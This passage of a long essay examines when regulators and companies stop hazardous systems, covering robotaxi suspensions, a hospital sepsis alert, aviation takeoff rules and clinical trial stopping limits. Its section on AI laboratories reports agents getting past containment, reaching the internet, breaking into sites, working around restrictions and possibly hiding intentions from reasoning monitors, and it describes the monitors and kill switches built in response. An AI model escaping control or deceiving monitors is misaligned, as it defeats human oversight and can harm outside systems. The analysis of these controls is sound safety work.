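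The timing suggests that seeing the injury was not enough to cause the suspension. DMV officials watched video of the woman being hit on 3 October, and Cruise's cars kept driving for another three weeks. According to Cruise employees, some officials were so shocked that they had their heads in their hands and did not watch the whole video. If so, the vivid first impact may have delayed the suspension by distracting officials from the movement that revealed the fault.

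The dragging and Cruise's silence about it are harder to separate, because the DMV learned of them together. The silence was some evidence of hazard, because a regulator relies on a company's reports to judge how often its cars fail, and a company that leaves out the worst part of one crash may have left out other things. But officials were also angry. A consultant told Cruise that, according to the governor's office, the DMV was "pissed" and did not believe it had seen the full video.

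The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is a rough comparison because it received the full video within hours of its own meeting with Cruise on 3 October. It opened an investigation two weeks later, while Cruise's cars were still running. NHTSA had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Perhaps the DMV would also have investigated first if Cruise had been open with it, but the two agencies have different duties and powers.

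Cruise later estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco are in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every 2.6 million miles. If every collision caused by the fault seriously injured someone, the fault alone would have caused serious-injury crashes at roughly 3% to 26% of the human rate.

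Cruise's range may be optimistic. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of seeing such a collision by then was about 40% if they occur once every 10 million miles, but only 5% if they occur once every 100 million miles. The estimate also doesn't cover other faults that the DMV might have worried about.

On 26 October, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city, citing its new estimate, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve trust. By early November it had a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October, but it never regained its permit to drive without a human. General Motors eventually stopped funding the robotaxi service. The fault itself can hardly explain why the withdrawal lasted so long after engineers had written a fix, though the DMV also wanted Cruise to show that the fix worked and to explain its missing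 footage.

In 2023, the law also allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes incidents in August 2023 in which Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV had no milder power, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. When a regulator's only option is drastic, it should demand more evidence before acting, and some moderate hazards will continue. Since April 2026, the DMV has also been able to restrict a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road, or require a human in the car.

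### Judging a machine's crash more harshly

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had not mentioned it. The crash produced 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, the largest spike Cruise had ever had. Cruise's executives focused on correcting the story, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that this focus led them to tell everyone about the Nissan and omit the dragging.

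In *Machines versus humans*, Liu, Du and Xu (2019) asked people about a hypothetical crash that injured or killed someone, and varied whether a self-driving car or a human driver had caused it. Participants judged the crash more severe when the self-driving car had caused it, although the harm was the same.

But people do not always blame the machine more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants who was to blame when a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less. In the Tempe crash, both the software and the operator failed. People who react this way could underestimate a software fault because a careless human was also involved.

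A stronger reaction to a machine's crash can also be reasonable, because a software fault may exist in every car in the fleet, while one driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers. People in these experiments judged severity and blame, not whether to withdraw a fleet, so the results cannot show how much of a regulator's reaction is excessive.

### A dead cat and a low crash rate

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi killed KitKat, a cat who had lived for six years at a shop in San Francisco's Mission District and greeted passersby. Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025) reports that residents built a memorial and that Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on driverless cars. According to KQED, the death caused national outrage and made KitKat a symbol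 of resistance to robotaxis and the technology industry.

The death of one cat is very weak evidence of how often robotaxis hurt people, but it may show one way they fail. The shop's owner said KitKat was under the car when it ran over him, and a car that cannot detect something underneath it could also endanger a person, as in the Cruise crash. Fielder, however, mainly objected that companies were making choices about neighbourhoods without asking residents for their consent, and a low crash rate doesn't resolve that objection.

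Waymo's crash rate is certainly low. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

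Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. The company calculated these figures itself, but it uses federally required crash reports, publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. Human drivers often fail to report crashes. Waymo corrects for this only in the middle row of the table, so the other two rows probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

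The comparison has important limits. Waymo has not driven enough miles to give a separate result for deaths. The human figures exclude freeways. The data combine many versions of the software, so they don't show whether the latest one is better or worse. They also count only crashes, so a car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off isn't counted unless it hits someone.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 cases in one school year in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its recall report to NHTSA lists 12 citations and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses.

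Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo had finished installing the main fix on 17 November. The NTSB then opened an investigation into school bus incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026 and another two days later. This evidence is not enough to call Waymo's refusal a missed stop, because none of the reported passes before the recall caused a collision. But the new school bus incidents after the fix give good reason to think that the hazard remained. In late January, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child.

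### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban followed incidents that hurt nobody. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic.

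InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a recall notice describing six earlier cases in Phoenix, five of them on one day in April, in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. According to the notice, cars might enter such zones "at speed" because they failed to recognise them or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, made changes and gradually resumed from late July. The DMV found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones anyway.

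This looks more like a response to the hazard than the outrage over KitKat does. Workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes after a repair, which shows that the repair was inadequate. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't contradict this, because the company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. But we don't know how dangerous the cars were. Nobody has published a replay of these incidents with workers in the cars' path, or compared how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

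The stop was also narrower than Cruise's. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in other states, but only five of its 13 operating areas had used freeways, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The ban could still reduce safety if passengers switched to human drivers who were less safe than Waymo's cars, but this effect can't be estimated without comparing the two on freeways.

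Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Some cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

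Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for companies to expand. Waymo's figures already show a twentyfold difference in serious injuries on ordinary streets. But Reimer warned that the software keeps changing, so a record built over several years may not describe the cars now on the road.

### A sepsis alert that was noisy and missed most cases

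A warning that fails to appear on a hospital screen is harder to notice than a car in a closed lane. One hospital's experience with an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, shows how much this can matter. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly calculated a patient's risk of sepsis, and many hospitals used it to alert staff.

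The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients. Fever had become a much poorer sign of bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alerts. These were hard to miss because each one interrupted somebody.

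The model also had a quieter problem that predated the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared its scores with the diagnoses from 38,455 stays at the same hospital in 2018 and 2019. At the hospital's alert threshold, the results were:

| | Sepsis (2,552 stays) | No sepsis (35,903 stays) |
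|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, so a different threshold would mostly have traded missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse.

Staff would have struggled to notice the 1,709 misses as they happened. Doctors who recognise sepsis without an alert have no particular reason to think about the software, and if they recognise it late, they may blame the disease. The researchers found the misses by reviewing thousands of past records. If the pandemic had not increased the number of false alerts, the hospital might have kept the model running until someone did such a review.

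Not every missed case harmed a patient, because doctors often recognised sepsis themselves. That also made the 843 correct alerts less useful than they appear, since doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of those cases. Switching the model off therefore probably did patients little harm, and it spared staff thousands of false alarms. The hospital may have made the right decision even though it had noticed only the lesser of the model's two faults.

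Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the original model gave patients with sepsis higher scores than patients without. It did so 87% of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so an evaluation that ignored this timing would have made the model look worth keeping.

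Clinicians also stop alerts one at a time, by overriding them. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), Nanji, Seger and colleagues studied warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode 73% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of warning studied, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type. It was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings, 96.5% for allergy warnings and 2.2% for warnings that a drug was unsuitable for a patient's kidneys.

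An overall override rate would hide this difference. A hospital trying to reduce needless interruptions could safely remove many duplicate-drug warnings, but it would be a mistake to remove the kidney warnings because doctors kept dismissing them. When a patient with weak kidneys gets the wrong dose, the harm can build up over days, and by then the doctor may no longer connect it with the warning.

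## AI laboratories pausing their own training runs

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted research on their own models. Most of OpenAI's stops affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Models at that stage often have tools for running code or searching for information, so they can do damage before any customer uses them. The laboratory that builds a system also monitors it, decides whether to stop and writes most of the public account.

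### A break-in and a threshold

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when this account was published on 18 August, while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs.

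OpenAI said it slowed down mainly because of the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had no part in the break-in, so the two reasons were separate.

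The break-in was vivid, but OpenAI's threshold was already in writing and applied whether or not anyone at the company found Astra frightening. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* dates the framework to 2023. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

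Still, the rule left a lot to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That is a weaker claim than saying Astra had them, but OpenAI chose to act on it. The framework also calls for adequate safeguards rather than a pause, so at first OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements. The two-week pause also covered other models, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

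Astra's test results suggest how severe an attack could be, while the break-in suggests how likely a model is to get out. A model poses little danger unless it has both the skill to attack and a way out, so evidence of both was a good reason to pause. But OpenAI gave both reasons for the same slowdown, so we can't tell whether it would have paused for two weeks without the break-in.

OpenAI also adopted a new procedure for stopping. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its written reasoning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm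 is false.

Under OpenAI's rule, staff can stop without a diagnosis but need one to continue, whereas staff at Knight Capital looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The rule will produce some false stops, and the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

### The run that continued for two and a half hours

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was working on a research question using a stored copy of the web. OpenAI believed it had cut the agent off from the live internet, but the agent reached an outside chatbot and sent it questions. Stan (2026) describes the response in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, drawing on OpenAI's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically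 but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's "kill switch failed", which could suggest that a person tried to use the switch and it didn't work. The article describes only the failure of the automatic shutdown, and Stan doesn't mention a failed attempt by a person either.

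It is less clear what staff did after acknowledging the alert. They may have assumed that the run had stopped, or spent the time investigating. Getting online from an offline environment seems like a clear violation of a critical security boundary. If OpenAI classified the alert that way, its August rule called for a pause about two hours before the actual one. The alarm worked but the response was late, as at Citigroup, where the covering desk had hundreds of accurate alerts and did not act on them.

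An earlier cue was that the agent had tried to reach search engines directly and failed, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. A failed attempt is evidence that the agent may try something else, but it is easy to ignore because it does no harm.

### Why a milder incident led to a wide pause

北京商报 reports that OpenAI considered the September incident less severe than earlier ones but called it an important signal for improving its defences. According to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and had tested the system further. ChatGPT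 and the service for outside developers kept running.

A mild incident can justify a wide pause if it shows that a safeguard doesn't work. OpenAI had a safety case for this training, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the work was safe. In the incident report, OpenAI says the argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did detect the breach, but the first assumption was false, and it may have been false for other runs too.

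Suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 10% chance that its containment was seriously leaky. Suppose also that the chance of a breach within the first few weeks was 50% if the containment was leaky and 2% if it was sound. (All three figures are invented.) After one breach, the chance that the containment is leaky rises from 10% to about 74%. The increase is the same whether the agent, once online, asked a chatbot a harmless question or launched an attack, because either shows that there is a way out.

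The breach strengthens this argument because it came just after OpenAI had tightened its controls. California's regulator could reason the same way when Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a repair. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. OpenAI decided to abandon the run and start a new one with more measures to align the model. It could have closed the network gap and continued the run if that had been its only worry.

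*Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI on 23 October, describes later tests in which the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. This suggests that the hazard was real, although it doesn't show why OpenAI paused.

In August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models above a certain capability. Better monitoring finds more incidents even if models behave exactly as before, so the increase does not mean that models had become more dangerous. The September breach is good evidence of a flaw in the containment, but not of a worsening trend.

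The other explanation is that OpenAI paused because it was getting a lot of public attention. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Two days later, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. On 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the United Nations Security Council.

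OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. TechSpot reports that earlier that day the company had disclosed more incidents, and that a separate report had linked its agents to an attempt to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt, and the department found no evidence of damage. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connects the pause to government websites, but OpenAI's incident report connects it to the chatbot.

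Staff ended the affected run on 20 September, five days before the public heard about it, so publicity about that incident can't explain the first stop. The wider pause is harder to explain because the statement that IANS quotes gives only the order of the two decisions. The incident itself is the likelier cause if OpenAI decided on the pause within a day or so of the first stop, but if it decided on 25 September, that day's bad news may have mattered more. The scope of the pause doesn't identify the cause either, because the embarrassing incidents on government websites also involved agents with tools.

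Comparing the two pauses does not settle the question either. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious than the chatbot incident, yet the September pause was at least as broad as the one in August. We would expect this whether OpenAI was responding to a failure of its new safeguards or to public attention, which had grown since the summer. There was already political pressure in August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a wave of concern about security incidents at several laboratories and growing efforts in Congress to introduce a kill switch bill.

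At least one other pause seems to have followed what staff observed. OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a new model that could work for long periods, after incidents in which it worked around its safeguards. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then built monitoring that examines whole sequences of actions. No single action was striking enough to frighten anyone, but this account also comes from the company.

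Commercial pressure could have encouraged or discouraged a pause. A pause delays the next product, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. But a pause may reassure investors and lawmakers, and saying that a model might be critically good at hacking advertises its capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings. There are only a few cases, and the company reported them itself while under heavy commercial and political pressure, so they can't establish its motives.

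### What Anthropic found by looking back

In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It cited a 186-page report on its risks. But Anthropic had missed some failures and found them only by searching old records.

According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs during July and August and found three in which Claude had reached real systems outside the test. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

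That mistake makes the models' behaviour look less alarming, since they had reason to think their targets were imaginary. Anthropic checked this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic nevertheless considered the misbehaviour narrow, because the models kept to the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

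In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

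In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police treated it as spam. They called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Web agents routinely fill in forms, so the action may not have looked suspicious unless someone read the submitted text.

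OpenAI's monitoring, by comparison, raised an alert within minutes in September. The laboratories' main stops began in different ways:

| Stop | What led to it | Alarm or review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August | Tests of what the model could do | Review |
| OpenAI ends one training run, September | An alert from its monitoring | Alarm |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | A false assumption in its safety case | Review, following an alarm |
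| Anthropic suspends live internet access, October | Past actions on real websites | Review |

A review can't prevent the incidents it finds, but it can uncover times when a laboratory should have stopped and no alarm went off. Anthropic's review also gave the company a reason to stop more readily, because a laboratory that can take two months to notice a false police tip can't count on interrupting the next one in time. Cutting off internet access protects real websites even when monitoring misses something, but it makes the tests less realistic.

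Anthropic has since added a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, which can act before harm happens. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get online. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it responds to attempts as well as successes, it could catch an agent at the stage where OpenAI's agent had failed to reach a search engine. By late September, 北京商报 reports, Anthropic had also paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

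### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI's new stop mechanism addresses the delay of 20 September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The software stores permissions temporarily, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds that OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

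In September, the agent's run continued for about 2 hours and 42 minutes after its first successful query. The alert came 12 minutes after that query. If an automatic stop had followed 35 seconds after the alert, the run would have continued for less than 13 minutes after the query. Nearly all of that time would have been before the alert, so faster detection would then help more than a faster switch.

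The 35 seconds also begin only after the decision to stop, which people may still take half an hour to make under the August rule. OpenAI has automated that decision for the clearest cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that training now takes place offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

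The September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so it matters what happens when the mechanism breaks. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all requests for output from the jobs it controls. A technical fault will then stop many harmless jobs instead of leaving a dangerous one running, which is reasonable if outages are short and rare.

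OpenAI also changed what it requires before a model can proceed. On 28 September, three days after announcing the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Its November rules add a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A written safety case can make stops depend less on how alarming an incident looks, because staff can check whether an assumption has failed, though the company still writes the assumptions and decides when one has failed.

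All these procedures depend on monitoring that can detect the danger. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Part of that monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, but Fortune (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. A model that did hide them could be very dangerous and still show few signs of it in monitoring.

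### What critics and former staff say

Some experts doubt that a kill switch would work well outside the laboratory. Stan cites Bloomberg's reporting that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. Control Room avoids much of these problems because it covers research jobs on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

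Former employees have criticised how OpenAI and Anthropic make decisions. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, had said neither company was acting responsibly.

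These critics mainly fear that labs will fail to pause when they should. The public record is weak on this, because a company announces the pauses it makes but has little reason to list the times staff considered a pause and carried on. Former staff may know of such times, but general complaints about company culture don't show how often they happened or whether the danger was real.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic can still pause when it sees a hazard, but it now has more freedom to weigh the hazard against what its competitors are doing.

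## Writing stop criteria that follow the hazard

If a company waits until after an incident to decide whether to pause, it will weigh the headlines and the launch date along with the danger. It can instead write a stop criterion in advance, specifying what evidence will be enough to stop a system. The criterion will track the hazard only as well as that evidence does. Aviation and medicine have used such criteria for decades and have learned how they can fail.

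### The takeoff speed after which pilots keep going

Before each takeoff, an airliner's crew looks up a speed called V1. If the pilots begin to stop by V1, the plane can halt on the remaining runway. If an engine fails at V1 or later, the plane can still take off and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore tells pilots in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* not to reject a takeoff after V1 unless they have reason to conclude that the plane is unsafe or unable to fly.

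*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) reports that some airlines and manufacturers also set a speed below V1, typically 80 or 100 knots. Below that speed, pilots stop for any fault. Between that speed and V1, they stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling.

These steps match the formula for the stop threshold in the first worked example. A needless stop does little harm at 60 knots but a great deal at 150, so the pilot should demand more evidence for stopping as the plane speeds up. Most modern airliners also suppress system warnings from about 80 knots until the plane has climbed to 1,500 feet, which keeps minor faults from startling the crew into a high-speed stop. The designers have to decide correctly which faults are minor.

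Pilots still break the rule. The FAA estimates that crews reject one takeoff in 3,000, usually at low speed. By the end of 2003, 97 rejected takeoffs had led to an accident or serious incident in which the plane ran off the runway. In 55% of them the crew began to stop after V1, and in about 52% the plane could apparently have taken off. Engine trouble prompted only about a fifth, and the rest began with burst tyres, noises, vibrations, warning lights and similar problems. In one case, the copilot's side window opened at four knots above V1. An open window is loud and alarming, but an airliner can normally fly with one. The crew rejected the takeoff, and the plane hit a blast fence, tore open its left wing and caught fire.

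The sample contains only rejected takeoffs that ended badly, so the 52% is not the share of all rejected takeoffs that were needless. It is also hard to count the crews who saw a warning and rightly kept going, because airlines rarely report such flights to outsiders.

In 1993, the aviation industry published a training aid on when to reject a takeoff. Van Es compared 135 accidents and serious incidents from before and after its publication in which crews began to stop after V1, the takeoff decision speed. The rate of these events per takeoff fell by about 25%, although better engines and tyres may explain that. The share of crews who, in hindsight, should have continued the takeoff fell only from 51% to 44%.

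Van Es argues that the errors persist because pilots have instruments and clear rules for engine failures but little guidance on what makes a plane "unsafe to fly". Vivid cues therefore influence decisions about the exception to the V1 rule. When a tyre burst during a takeoff from Frankfurt, the captain heard a loud bang, felt the worst vibration he had known, and concluded that the plane could not fly safely. He managed to stop on the runway, but the crews in 90% of van Es's cases did not.

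Publicity can also distort priorities across a whole industry. The FAA warned airlines in its alert *Preventing accidents following rejected takeoff (RTO)* that coverage of a recent landing accident may have obscured the greater danger of rejected takeoffs.

### Stopping a clinical trial early

A pilot applies V1 once per flight, but people who monitor an AI system check its record repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. They usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the treatments were equally good. If they check five times and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to 14.2%, according to *Study design*.

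Most cancer trials once had no predetermined stopping rules at all, as Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported. Researchers now commonly set stricter limits in advance. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare three sets of limits for a trial with five evenly spaced checks:

| Method | p-value needed at the first four checks | At the last check |
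|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Peto | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Very small at first, then rising | About 0.04 |

A Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots from stroke patients used such a limit. The researchers planned to enrol 690 people and to check the results after a quarter, a half and three quarters of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first check, the limit was 0.0125. The result was 0.004 in favour of the procedure, which was below the limit, so they stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had joined, and including all of them barely changed the estimated benefit.

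Trials that stop early can overstate how well a treatment works. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials and examined those that crossed an O'Brien-Fleming limit halfway through. In a typical one, the treatment appeared to cut the risk of a bad outcome by 55%, when the true figure was 39%, because trials cross the limit partly by chance. The treatment was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of these trials, so the early results were nearly always right about the direction of the effect, even when they overstated its size.

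The same selection would affect an AI system stopped after a bad week. The stop may well be justified, but the week's error rate will tend to overstate how bad the system is. Before withdrawing it for good, the operator should measure the error rate again on fresh cases. A stricter limit is a poor substitute, since in the simulations it reduced the exaggeration only slightly, and it took about 250 bad outcomes to keep the exaggeration below five percentage points.

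Stopping limits from medical trials also need adapting before anyone applies them to dangerous systems. The O'Brien-Fleming limits are hardest to cross at the start because a hasty claim of benefit can mislead doctors for years. If an agent may be doing damage, waiting for a large sample could do more harm than a needless pause.

### Counting errors with Wald's test

An agent can take hundreds of actions between two scheduled checks. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he described in 1945, updates after every observation. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

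Suppose an operator can tolerate 1 error per 1,000 actions but not 5 per 1,000. The operator accepts a 5% risk of stopping a tolerable system and a 10% risk of passing an intolerable one. After each action, the test asks how many times likelier the whole record is at the higher error rate than at the lower one. Taking the natural logarithm of this ratio turns multiplication into addition, so the operator only has to keep a running total:

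- An error is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 5 = 1.61.
- A clean action is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.004, because ln(0.995/0.999) = −0.004.
- The operator stops the system if the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.
- The system passes if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

The limits translate into simple counts. Clean actions include all those since the test began:

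| Errors so far | Stop if the latest error came after at most | Pass after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 562 clean actions |
| 1 | Never | 963 clean actions |
| 2 | 81 clean actions | 1,364 clean actions |
| 3 | 483 clean actions | 1,765 clean actions |

One error never stops the system, however alarming it looks, and two errors stop it only if they come early. The test's main advantage is that the operator responds to how often errors occur and ignores how each one feels.

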